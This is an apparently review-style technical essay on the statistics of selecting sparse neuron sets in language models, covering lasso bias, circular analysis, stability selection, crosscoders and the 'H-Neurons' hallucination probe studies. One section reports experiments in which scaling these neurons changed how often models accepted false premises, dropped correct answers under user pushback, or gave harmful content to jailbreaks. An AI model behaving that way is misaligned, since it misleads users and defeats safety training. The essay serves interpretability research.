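The elastic net selects neuron 1 alone only for penalties between 0.44 and 0.5. Its weights are small because both of its penalty terms shrink them. Zou and Hastie correct for this by multiplying all the weights by the same factor, which does not change which neurons are selected.

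The regression selects neuron 1 because its correlation is 0.02 higher than neuron 2's. If the scores and the label are roughly normally distributed, the sampling error in this difference has a standard deviation of about 0.027 with 200 examples. In a little under a quarter of samples of this size, neuron 2 has the higher correlation and the regression selects it instead. With 1,000 examples, this happens in about 5% of samples.

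At r = 0.97 the limit becomes negative, so neuron 2 never gets a positive weight. It gets a small negative weight once λ falls below about 0.0025, although its own correlation with the label is +0.48. A weight describes a neuron's relation to the label with the other selected neurons held fixed, and that can have the opposite sign to the plain correlation. Chen and colleagues kept only neurons with positive weights, on the grounds that higher scores on these neurons go with more hallucination, but the sign of a weight doesn't establish that on its own.

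Most probes use logistic loss instead of squared error, so the exact limits differ, but the rule for entering the model has the same form. A weight stays at zero unless changing it would reduce the loss at a rate greater than λ.

### Correlated groups and the limit set by sample size

Zou and Hastie note that the lasso tends to select only one variable from a group of highly correlated ones. If two neurons have identical scores, the lasso has no unique solution. Suppose the best total weight for the pair is 0.3. Giving all of it to one neuron or 0.15 to each produces the same prediction and the same penalty, so the selection depends on details of the software. An L2 penalty or an elastic net gives the two neurons equal weights, because an even split minimizes the sum of squares.

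They also prove a bound for neurons that are similar but not identical. If two neurons' elastic-net weights have the same sign, the difference between the weights, divided by the size of the label vector, is at most √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂, where ρ is the correlation between the neurons and λ₂ is the strength of the L2 penalty. If λ₂ is 1, the bound is 0.45 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.14 at 0.99.

In another simulation, 15 of 40 inputs mattered, in three groups of five near-copies. The lasso kept a median of 11 inputs and the elastic net kept 16, and the elastic net's median error was about a quarter lower. The elastic net's longer list is a better guide to how widely the signal is spread across inputs, but like any probe, it cannot show which neurons the model uses.

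The lasso also cannot select more variables than there are training examples. Zou and Hastie illustrate this with leukaemia data that had 7,129 genes but only 38 training samples. The lasso could have selected at most 38 genes, whereas the elastic net selected 45 and classified all 34 test samples correctly.

The same limit applies to L1-penalised logistic regression, apart from ties. In a model with 348,160 neurons, a probe trained on 300 examples can select at most 300 neurons, or 0.09%, however the model represents the behaviour. A finding that fewer than 0.1% of neurons suffice would then follow from the sample size alone. This does not explain the result of Gao and colleagues, whose probe was trained on about 2,000 responses, but it could matter in studies with small datasets.

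### What a large search finds by chance

Even without regression, researchers can get a short list by scoring each neuron separately and keeping those with the highest scores. Suppose no neuron has any relation to the label. With n examples, the correlation between a single neuron and the label will still differ from zero by about 1/√n, or 0.03 for 1,000 examples. Among p independent neurons, the largest chance correlation is near

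√(2 ln p / n).

For 348,160 neurons, the largest chance correlation is about 0.16 with 1,000 examples and about 0.36 with 200. The number of neurons matters less than the number of examples, because p appears only inside a logarithm. With the 1,769,472 neurons of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the figure for 1,000 examples rises only to 0.17. Real neurons correlate with each other, so they behave like a smaller number of independent ones, but this lowers the figure only modestly. If the 348,160 neurons behaved like 10,000 independent ones, it would still be about 0.14 with 1,000 examples.

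A probe that combines several such neurons can look much more impressive. With 1,000 examples, the 50 strongest correlations among 348,160 unrelated neurons average about 0.13 in size. The sum of those 50 neurons' scores, with signs reversed for negative correlations, correlates at about 0.67 with the label. If half the examples are positive, the AUROC is about 0.90 on the data used for the selection, but its expected value on new data is 0.5.

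Neuroscientists call this mistake circular analysis, or double dipping. In a typical case, a researcher searches a brain scan for the locations that respond most strongly to a task, then uses the same scan to report how strongly those locations respond. The selection favours locations where noise raised the measured response, so the reported strength is too high even if the response is real. Economists call a similar effect the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the prize the most.

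With too few examples, researchers can also miss a neuron that has a real relation to the label, or overestimate its correlation. Suppose the true correlation is 0.2 and researchers have 200 examples. To stand out from the chance correlations, the neuron's measured correlation has to exceed about 0.36, which happens in about 1% of samples. In those samples, the measured value is almost twice the true one. In the other 99%, researchers are likely to miss the neuron. With 1,000 examples, the threshold falls to 0.16, and the measured correlation exceeds it about 90% of the time.

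### Testing a selection on data that did not shape it

To avoid circular analysis, researchers need to set some examples aside before they make any choice that depends on the labels, including the choice of neurons, penalty, layer and token positions. These examples are used only for the final score. If researchers need to compare several penalties, they can use a nested split, in which they divide the remaining examples again, fit a model with each penalty on one part, and compare the models on the other.

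This rule is easy to break by accident. Suppose researchers pick the best 50 of the unrelated neurons using all 1,000 examples, then set 200 aside to test a probe. Those 200 examples contributed to the selection, so they contain the same chance correlations, and the test would still give an AUROC of about 0.90. Zou and Hastie avoided this in the leukaemia study. They first narrowed the genes to the 1,000 that differed most between the two types of leukaemia, and did so separately within each training fold.

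A nested split gives a fair estimate of how well a procedure predicts new examples of the same kind. It does not rule out substitutes, since neuron 2 in the earlier example would pass the same test as neuron 1. The held-out examples must also be independent of the others in the relevant way, and splitting by topic or template is often a stricter test than splitting at random.

To check the search itself, researchers shuffle the labels, which destroys any relation between the neurons and the behaviour, and rerun the entire procedure, including the choice of penalty. Repeating this many times shows how strong a result the procedure tends to produce by chance. This check accounts for correlations between neurons, which the formula for the largest chance correlation ignores. But a result stronger than those from shuffled labels only shows that some relation exists. The relation could come from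 a difference between true and false answers, such as their length, and other neurons could have it too.

Stability selection addresses the choice of neurons more directly, by repeating the selection on many random halves of the data and keeping only neurons that are selected in a large enough share of the repetitions. Chen and colleagues fitted an elastic net to 20 such halves for each part of a citation and kept neurons selected more than 60% of the time. Removing those with negative weights left between 30 neurons (for document identifiers) and 224 (for titles). When they repeated the procedure with permuted labels, no neuron passed the 60% threshold.

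They also cite a result by Meinshausen and Bühlmann, who bounded the expected number of falsely selected variables, V:

E[V] ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) p),

where q is the average number of variables selected per repetition, π is the threshold and p is the number of candidates. With π = 0.6 and p = 1,769,472, the bound is below one only if q is below about 595. Chen and colleagues say that their bound is well below one but do not state q alongside it. For titles, q must be at least 134, because 224 neurons each appeared in more than 60% of the repetitions. At q = 134 the bound would be 0.05, but at q = 1,000 it would be 2.8.

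The bound also assumes that all irrelevant variables are equally likely to be selected. This probably doesn't hold for neurons, because an irrelevant neuron that correlates with a relevant one is more likely to be selected than other irrelevant neurons. Permuting the labels does not test for this problem, because it also removes the relevant neurons' relation to the label.

Twenty repetitions are also few for a threshold of 60%. A neuron the procedure would select half the time in the long run has a 13% chance of passing, and one it would select 70% of the time has a 23% chance of failing. More repetitions would reduce both errors.

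Stability selection can also discard a real signal when neurons are correlated. Suppose an L1 penalty selects one of two near-copies in each repetition, neuron 1 in 55% of repetitions and neuron 2 in 45%. Neither reaches the 60% threshold, so the procedure discards both, even though one of them was selected every time. If ten neurons share the signal equally, each is selected in about 10% of repetitions, and the procedure returns none of them. The elastic net makes this less likely because it tends to select near-copies together. Researchers can also group correlated neurons beforehand and count how often any member of a group is selected.

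### A false result from an L1 penalty in model comparison

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traced a misleading result to an L1 penalty in a related method, the crosscoder. Researchers use crosscoders to find out what changes when a developer trains a base model further, for example to turn it into a chatbot. A crosscoder is a small network that approximates the activations of both models as sums of shared learned units, or latents. Each latent has one activation f per input and two direction vectors, d_base and d_chat, for reconstructing the two models' activations.

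A latent whose base vector has almost no length contributes only to the chat model, so earlier researchers suggested that these "chat-only" latents were concepts the model acquired in chat training. But the L1 crosscoder's penalty, which is proportional to f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) for each latent, can produce short base vectors for two other reasons.

One of them is the effect that sets a weak neuron's weight to zero in the lasso. If a concept is present in both models but contributes less to the base model, a non-zero base vector may reduce the error by less than the penalty it adds. The base vector then shrinks to zero, and the crosscoder fails to reconstruct the concept's contribution to the base activations.

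The other reason is that the penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two separate ones. Suppose a concept is present in both models with activation 3 and direction vectors of length 1. A shared latent has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with activation 3, have a combined penalty of 3 + 3 = 6 and reconstruct the activations equally well. The crosscoder can therefore represent a shared concept with a latent that appears exclusive to the chat model. The researchers found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with nearly the same direction, although many were mostly active in different contexts.

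Minder and colleagues tested the chat-only latents by measuring how strongly each one's chat direction was present in the base model's activations and dividing this by its strength in the chat model's activations. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 that it is equally present in both. In the L1 crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 of the 73,728 latents were labelled chat-only. The ratio was above 0.6 for 2,132 of these (67.1%).

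They then trained a crosscoder with a different loss, called BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations in each batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero. This limits how many latents are active but does not penalise the length of their vectors, so it does not directly push a base vector towards zero. It also favours one shared latent over two separate ones, because the shared latent counts only once towards the limit. Both crosscoders had about 100 active latents per input. With BatchTopK, only 134 latents were chat-only, and one of them had a ratio above 0.6.

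The researchers repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. The table gives the number of latents that each crosscoder labelled as exclusive to the further-trained model and the percentage that failed the ratio test.

| Further-trained model | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 (67.1% false) | 134 (0.7% false) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 (49.5% false) | 97 (13.4% false) |
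| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 (58.1% false) | 17 (11.8% false) |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 (98.3% false) | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 (95.5% false) | 0 |

In the last two rows, BatchTopK produced no false claims, but only because it labelled no latents as exclusive. It is biased towards shared latents. For example, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, takes priority over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. BatchTopK could therefore miss some concepts that are specific to the chat model. When the researchers removed this bias by selecting latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents, but the number that passed their tests did not increase. On the first Gemma pair, BatchTopK found 301 strongly chat-specific latents, with ratios below 0.2, while L1 found 13.

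A causal test supported the correction. Minder and colleagues added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's own. They ranked the 3,176 most chat-specific latents in each crosscoder by the relative lengths of their two vectors. With BatchTopK, the top half removed 50% of the difference at the start of a response, and the bottom half removed 6%. With L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half. When they ranked the L1 latents by the ratio test, the top half did almost as well as with BatchTopK. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned useful latents, but vector length was a poor way to identify them.

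The researchers studied latents rather than neurons, and only in the middle layers of fairly small models. Still, a probe's zero weights have the same limitation as the zero-length vectors. For example, neuron 2 gets a weight of zero under a penalty of 0.4, although its correlation with the label is 0.48.

### What the theory leaves open

The mathematics of selection cannot show whether the signal in a particular network is spread out. If one neuron correlates with hallucination at 0.5 and all the others are unrelated to hallucination, L1 regression with plenty of data and a penalty of 0.4 selects that neuron and gives it a weight of 0.1. The regression selects the same neuron, with the same weight, if a thousand other neurons correlate with hallucination at 0.48 and with the first neuron at 0.9.

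In the network with a single informative neuron, the L1 penalty gives the right answer, while ridge regression on a finite sample would spread small weights over hundreds of thousands of irrelevant neurons. The use of an L1 penalty is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a short list. Cavus and colleagues found that most of the neurons their Gemma 3 4B probes selected had close correlates elsewhere in the model, but this may not be true of other models or behaviours. To find out, researchers have to measure the correlations, repeat the selection and intervene on the neurons it leaves out.

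## Probe studies: from sparse probing to hallucination neurons

If a probe that uses only a few neurons predicts a behaviour on examples that weren't used to select those neurons, its success is unlikely to be due to chance correlations. The neurons must carry some information about the behaviour or something correlated with it, even if an L1 penalty kept their number small.

### Fixing the number of neurons in advance

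An L1 penalty controls the number of selected neurons only indirectly. In k-sparse probing, researchers instead limit the probe to at most k neurons and measure how its performance changes as they vary k. If performance is high with one neuron and barely improves with a hundred, one neuron is enough to predict the feature. If performance keeps improving up to a thousand, the probe needs many neurons to predict the feature as well as it can.

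Gurnee and colleagues used this method in 2023 to study more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included parts of speech, the language of a text and the occupation of a person named in it. They searched each layer separately but still could not try every set of neurons. A layer of the one-billion-parameter model has 8,192 neurons, which form about 92 billion sets of three. Their simplest shortcut was to take the k neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the feature, then fit a logistic regression to those neurons alone.

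They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of positive examples it finds) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The chance level for F1 depends on how common the feature is, rather than being fixed at 0.5. If 20% of examples have the feature, a classifier that always predicts it has an F1 of 0.33. The table shows the average F1 on held-out examples, using the best layer for each feature and model.

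| Neurons (k) | Random neurons | Largest difference in average activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.573 | 0.832 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.857 |
| 4 | 0.690 | 0.874 |
| 8 | 0.755 | 0.890 |

One selected neuron did better than eight random ones. The choice among the five selection methods mattered little, since they all scored between 0.886 and 0.906 with eight neurons. To save computation, the researchers first narrowed each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest differences. If they drew the random neurons from this group, random neurons from the whole layer would probably do even worse.

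Truthfulness, the feature closest to hallucination, gave a much less sparse result. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that distinguish true from false statements in CounterFact, a dataset of factual completions. Probes with few neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept rising until about k = 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. It may have stopped rising there only because the filter left no more neurons to add. The researchers suspected that the probe was detecting something like confusion at an unexpected completion rather than falsehood itself.

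A curve that rises slowly can also hide sparsity if researchers define the feature too broadly. The Pythia study found separate neurons for different sports, so a probe for "athlete" needs several neurons even if one is enough for each sport. A large model can look less sparse than a small one for the same reason. If it has separate neurons for capital letters in abbreviations, shouting and code constants, it may have no single neuron for all text in capital letters.

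A high score can be misleading too. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but fewer than half of its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to affect the score much.

Gurnee and colleagues also warn that searching for the sparsest classifier can miss important neurons that are redundant in the dataset. For two-word phrases such as "social security", between one and five neurons usually stood out, but all of the top 50 in a layer had high F1 scores on their own. So a high score at k = 1 shows that one neuron is enough to predict the feature, but dozens of others may do nearly as well.

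A high probe score also doesn't mean the model depends on the neuron. When the researchers zeroed single neurons that predicted a person's gender, occupation or whether the person was alive, the model's ability to classify people in these ways hardly changed. They suggest the model may have computed the fact in an earlier layer, or other neurons may have compensated for the loss.

### Four percent of a model's features

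Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, had earlier compared probes that read a short list of neurons with a probe that read all of them. They studied four models, including the early transformers BERT and XLNet. They used "neuron" to mean any coordinate of a layer's output, not an MLP neuron. BERT has 9,984 of these, 768 in each of 13 layers (counting the input embeddings as a layer).

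The researchers trained an elastic-net probe on all the features and ranked them by the size of their weights. They then retrained the probe on the highest-ranked features, adding 1% of the total at a time, until its accuracy came within a chosen margin of the full probe's. The table gives their results for BERT on four tasks. Semantic tagging labels words by meaning, such as location or event. Chunking divides a sentence into phrases, and supertagging gives each word a detailed label for its syntactic role.

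| Task | Accuracy with all features | Features needed to come within 0.5 points | Features needed to come within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 96.04% | 400 (4%) | 250 (2.5%) |
| Semantic tagging | 92.09% | 400 (4%) | 250 (2.5%) |
| Chunking | 95.01% | 1,000 (10%) | 600 (6%) |
| Supertagging | 92.16% | 1,500 (15%) | 698 (7%) |

With 4% of the features, the probe scored 95.86% on part-of-speech tagging and 92.12% on semantic tagging, losing almost no accuracy. The syntactic tasks needed more features, though for supertagging the looser limit cut the number needed by more than half.

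The 4% figure makes the information look more concentrated than it is. The total of 9,984 features includes many near-repeats, because each BERT layer adds to a running sum and a coordinate often resembles the same coordinate in the next layer. The 400 features that make up the 4% are more than half the width of a single layer. ELMo, a recurrent model in the same study, needed 368 features for parts of speech, slightly fewer than BERT, but these are 12% of its total because it has only 3,072.

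Durrani and colleagues also tested their ranking by keeping 20% of the features and setting the rest to zero, without retraining the probe. For parts of speech in BERT, accuracy was 90.16% with the highest-ranked features and 28.45% with random ones. This comparison is biased against the random features because the probe had learned its weights with all the features present. A probe retrained on random features might do much better. Even without retraining, the gap was small for supertagging, with 75.13% for the highest-ranked features and 71.11% for random ones, and the researchers acknowledge that random neurons may do fairly well on this task.

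Their other check measured how well a probe could do by memorising words. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the probe to predict it. The probe got about 82% of these tags right with all of BERT's features and about 64% with the selected 400, although its accuracy on real parts of speech was nearly the same in both cases. The smaller probe's success on the real task is therefore better evidence that the features contain grammatical information.

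### How the hallucination study chose its neurons

Gao and colleagues applied sparse probing to a model's own false answers. They took questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset with short answers, and sampled ten responses to each. They kept a question only if all ten responses were correct, or if all ten were wrong and none was a refusal such as "I don't know". This gave them 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong examples.

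The researchers averaged the CETT scores separately over the answer tokens and the other tokens, so each response gave two lists of scores, for 4,000 lists in total. Only the 1,000 lists from the answer tokens of false responses were labeled positive. Lists from the answer tokens of correct responses were labeled negative so that the probe would not select neurons that respond to factual claims in general.

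Gao and colleagues' formula for the labels assigns 1 to correct answers. This is probably a misprint, because they treat 1 as meaning a false answer both when they describe the labels and when they interpret the results.

They then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty and called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. Elsewhere in the paper they define H-Neurons as those with non-zero weights, which would also include neurons with negative weights, those more active when the answer is correct. If the probe used such neurons but the reported share left them out, prediction required more neurons than the share suggests.

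The researchers tried several values of the penalty and chose the one that maximized the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. For example, if one penalty gives 80% and 57%, and a stronger one gives 78% and 60%, this rule selects the stronger penalty because its sum is higher (138 versus 137), even though its probe is less accurate. A set chosen only for prediction might therefore be larger and more accurate, and the reported share is not the smallest that predicts well.

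The filter on questions also makes the labels harder to interpret. No question contributed both correct and false responses to the training data, and questions that a model always gets wrong are probably about more obscure subjects. The probe might therefore detect unfamiliar subjects rather than false answers. To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare correct and false answers to the same question.

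### Results in six models

For the main test, Gao and colleagues sampled one response per question, which is closer to ordinary use than the filtered training data. They used questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open (general questions from the web), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NonExist (questions about invented things, such as who manufactures a medicine that does not exist). They had trained the probe only on TriviaQA. They also trained a probe on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the H-Neuron probe's accuracy in per cent, with the random-neuron probe's accuracy in brackets.

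| Model | H-Neurons per thousand | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.35 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.01 | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.10 | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.18 | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
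| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.02 | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.01 | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The H-Neurons did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and by more than 10 percentage points in 21 of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe used about nine neurons (0.02 per thousand) and scored 70.1% on TriviaQA. The H-Neurons also did better on biomedical questions, although Vaddi and Vaddi later tested transfer between subject areas more directly. Cavus and colleagues fitted their own probe to Gemma 3 4B and reached an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA with nine neurons. Together these results are strong evidence that a very small set of neurons can predict hallucination much better than chance.

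The exception is Llama 3.1 8B on invented things, where the H-Neurons scored 43.1% and random neurons 50.6%, but Gao and colleagues write that H-Neurons did better "across all models and evaluation settings". If half of the responses in this set were hallucinations, an accuracy below 50% means the probe flagged a larger share of acceptable responses than of hallucinations. One poor result among 24 does not undermine the general pattern, but anyone using this probe to catch invented facts in this model would do worse than guessing.

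The random neurons also did better than 50% in every comparison, though sometimes only slightly. In Gemma 3 4B they scored 62.0% on TriviaQA. Overlap with the H-Neurons is very unlikely to explain this, because a random draw of 35 neurons from 348,160 would include one of the 35 H-Neurons only about once in 280 draws. Many other neurons must therefore have scores that differ between correct and false answers. In Llama 3.3 70B, the random neurons scored 68.4%, more than halfway from chance to the H-Neurons' 82.7%.

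This does not necessarily mean that hundreds of thousands of neurons take part in hallucination. A few neurons could have shifted the scores of all the others in their layers because of how CETT is normalised. The random neurons might also reflect something simple, such as the length of the answer or how common its words are.

The table has no results for a probe trained on all the neurons, so it is unclear how much of the available information the H-Neurons capture. For Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, the 35 neurons would contain nearly everything a linear probe can use if a full probe scored 78%, but would miss a great deal if it scored 95%. The study also reports only one set size per model, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes with the number of neurons, as the k-sparse probing curves do. Its results are therefore compatible with the CounterFact result, in which a few neurons did poorly and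 accuracy kept rising as the researchers added hundreds more.

Random neurons are also a weak baseline. Comparing against them shows that selecting neurons helps, but not whether a different set of 35, selected just as carefully after removing the first 35, would do as well.

### Turning the neurons up and down

Gao and colleagues then tested whether the H-Neurons affect the model's behavior by multiplying the activation of every H-Neuron by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model generated text. A factor of 0 silences the neurons and a factor of 1 leaves them unchanged.

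They expected the neurons to promote what they call over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they seem to want at the expense of truth or safety. They measured how often each model accepted a false premise in a question (such as that cats have feathers), followed false information in its prompt, abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, and gave harmful information in response to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training).

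Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all four tests. It rose by an average of about 3.0 percentage points per unit of the factor in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, or roughly 9 and 7 points over the whole range. The increase was not always steady; in Gemma 3 4B, for example, the tendency to give in to an objecting user rose and then fell.

The researchers argue that multiplying a neuron's activation by some factor multiplies its CETT score by nearly the same factor. This is a good approximation if the neuron contributes little to its layer. For example, if its output vector is 1% as long as the layer's and points in the same direction, tripling its activation raises its score from 0.01 to 0.029. If the vector is 30% as long, the score rises from 0.30 to only 0.56. Even for small contributions, the approximation applies only to the neuron's own layer,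 so the model's behaviour may not change in proportion.

The description of these experiments mentions no control with random neurons, although the prediction test had one. Changing the activations of any few dozen neurons might make a model less careful. That kind of general disruption would probably increase compliance whether the researchers suppressed or amplified the neurons, but suppression tended to reduce it. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that the H-Neurons influence compliance. They are weaker evidence about hallucination, because none of the four tests measures how often a model gives false answers to ordinary questions.

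### Are the neurons already there before instruction tuning?

All six models had gone through instruction tuning, which trains a base model, one that only continues text, to follow instructions. To find out whether the H-Neurons arise at this stage, Gao and colleagues applied each probe, without retraining it, to the corresponding base model. Base models do not reliably answer questions in a fixed format, so they ended each prompt with "Answer:" and stopped the output at the first line break.

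The AUROC was well above 0.5 for all six models on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ, and it exceeded 0.86 on TriviaQA for both Mistral models. The researchers also ranked all neurons by how much instruction tuning had changed their weights, from 0 for the largest change to 1 for the smallest. A random set of neurons would average about 0.5. The H-Neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models, so instruction tuning had changed them less than most neurons, though the difference could be modest outside Mistral Small.

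Gao and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons emerge during pre-training, when a model first learns to predict text. The transfer results support the view that these neurons already carry information about hallucination before instruction tuning. But the researchers compared the AUROC with guessing, not with probes that read random neurons. Random neurons did better than guessing in the instruction-tuned models, and they might well do so in the base models too. In that case, pre-training would have spread the information across many more neurons than the H-Neurons. The small changes in weights are not conclusive either, because a neuron with the same weights can behave differently if it receives different inputs from earlier layers.

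## Repeating the selection: stability, substitutes and random neurons

Gao and colleagues selected about 35 hallucination neurons in Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen, in *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, repeated the procedure on the same model and selected 38. Cavus and colleagues selected between 4 and 10, depending on the questions they used. All three used an L1-penalised probe with CETT scores as input.

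The counts of 35 and 38 are close, and so are the two probes' accuracies on TriviaQA (76.9% and 76.5%). But lists of similar length can contain different neurons, and Nguyen does not say how many of the 38 were on the original list. To find out whether particular neurons carry the signal, researchers have to repeat the selection and compare which neurons are chosen each time.

### Loosening the penalty

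The top-ranked neuron in Nguyen's probe, number 4288 in layer 20, had a very large weight. When Nguyen loosened the L1 penalty, this neuron dropped out, although a weaker penalty usually leaves more neurons in the probe. The neuron also failed several causal tests.

A neuron can drop out this way if it mixes information that other neurons carry separately. Suppose the label is the sum of two independent signals. Neurons A and B each carry one signal, and neuron C carries a noisy mixture of both. C might have a correlation of 0.80 with the label, while A and B each have 0.71. Under a strong penalty, the regression selects only C. As the penalty weakens, A and B enter and C's weight shrinks towards zero, because C adds no information to A and B together. In a finite sample, C may drop out completely. Nguyen's essay does not establish that this happened to neuron 4288, but the example shows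 why a high rank under one penalty is poor evidence that a neuron is important.

### Five checks on the hallucination neurons

Cavus and colleagues propose five checks for any claim that a few neurons are responsible for a behaviour. They measure how strongly the selected neurons correlate with others, repeat the selection on resampled data, compare the selected neurons with the top of an L2 ranking, compare interventions on the selected neurons with interventions on random ones, and look for the same neurons in other datasets and models.

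They applied these checks to Gemma 3 4B and to MedGemma 4B, a medical model with the same architecture, using 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. The table gives each probe's AUROC, with the number of selected neurons in brackets.

| Questions | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 (9) | 0.735 (4) |
| BioASQ | 0.974 (8) | 0.955 (7) |
| NQ-Open | 0.628 (4) | 0.612 (2) |

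These results support the claim that very few neurons can predict hallucination, although the prediction is weak on NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues also say that their probes exceed the original gaps on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but this comparison is not valid because the gaps are calculated differently. Their gap is the AUROC minus 0.5, which is 0.311 for Gemma on TriviaQA. The original gap of 0.149 is the H-Neuron probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of a probe that reads random neurons. If a probe that reads nine random neurons had an AUROC of 0.65, the gap of 0.311 would fall to 0.161. Cavus and colleagues also say that the original gaps come from a different model family, but all three match the original results for Gemma 3 4B.

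Cavus and colleagues' test is probably easier as well. They sampled ten responses to each question and kept the question only if all ten contained the correct answer or none did. Gao and colleagues filtered their training data in a similar way but tested the probe on single responses to unfiltered questions. Cavus and colleagues appear to have filtered the test questions too, which leaves out the uncertain cases. They also counted refusals as wrong answers, so a probe could score well partly by detecting refusals. Gao and colleagues excluded refusals from training.

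The table shows the results of the first three checks for Gemma 3 4B. The TriviaQA row comes from a separate run that selected ten neurons instead of nine.

| Questions | Neurons selected | With a correlation above 0.7 to an unselected neuron | Mean Jaccard similarity across resamples | Also at the top of the L2 ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
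| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close correlate outside the list. The neurons' strongest correlations ranged from 0.61 to 0.97. This is good evidence that the L1 penalty selected among related neurons, but a correlate isn't always a substitute. Suppose a selected neuron has a correlation of 0.5 with the label. A second neuron that correlates with it at 0.7 could have any correlation with the label from −0.27 to 0.97. If the two neurons correlate at 0.97 instead, that range narrows to between 0.27 and 0.70. Many of the 19 may have good substitutes, but we can't tell how many from the correlations alone.

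CETT may also have raised some of these correlations. It divides by the length of the layer's output, so two neurons with steady outputs in the same layer can have highly correlated scores even if their activations are unrelated. This does not matter for the question of which inputs a CETT probe could use, but it does matter if the correlations are supposed to show that the model itself stores the same information many times.

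A more direct test would be to delete the selected neurons, refit the probe and measure how much its AUROC drops, as Donnelly and Roegiest did with the sentiment neuron. Cavus and colleagues do not report such a test.

The disagreement with the L2 ranking is hard to interpret. Cavus and colleagues refitted the probe with an L2 penalty and took the same number of top-ranked neurons as the L1 probe had selected. Only one of the ten TriviaQA neurons was on both lists. They treat an overlap below 50% as a warning, because an L2 penalty spreads weight across correlated neurons.

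The overlap can also depend on the strength of the L2 penalty. Suppose 20 identical neurons each correlate with the label at 0.5, and another neuron, uncorrelated with them, correlates with the label at 0.3. An L1 penalty below 0.3 keeps the uncorrelated neuron and may keep only one of the 20 copies. With an L2 penalty of 1, the uncorrelated neuron gets a weight of 0.15 and each copy gets 0.024, so the uncorrelated neuron ranks first. With an L2 penalty of 100, it gets 0.0030 and each copy gets 0.0042, so it ranks last, even though it is the only one of the 21 neurons without a substitute. A low overlap is a reason to look for correlated groups, but it doesn't show that the L1 probe chose the wrong neurons.

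### What a Jaccard similarity of 0.47 supports

To test stability, Cavus and colleagues drew five bootstrap samples, each the same size as the original training set and drawn from it at random with replacement. They repeated the selection on each sample and compared the resulting lists of neurons in pairs. Vaddi and Vaddi ran a similar test with five random seeds in each of 60 experiments. Their mean Jaccard similarity was 0.467, almost the same as the 0.47 that Cavus and colleagues found on TriviaQA. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the neurons reflect a "genuine signal", whereas Cavus and colleagues regard any similarity below 0.7 as a warning against claims of localisation.

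Two lists of equal length with a Jaccard similarity of 0.47 share about 64% of their neurons, or about six neurons in lists of ten. Two random lists of ten from Gemma's 348,160 neurons would almost never share any. The selection is therefore far from random, but it returns a substantially different list each time.

This agreement is weaker evidence of a real signal when the runs share more data, because a chance correlation in the shared examples can appear in both runs. Suppose none of the 348,160 neurons has any relation to the label, the neurons are independent of each other, and researchers keep the ten with the strongest correlations. Lists from two bootstrap samples would share about 1% of their neurons. Lists from two random subsets that each contain 80% of the examples would share about 14%, a Jaccard similarity of about 0.08. If both runs used the same examples, the lists would be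 identical, with a similarity of 1, even though there is no signal.

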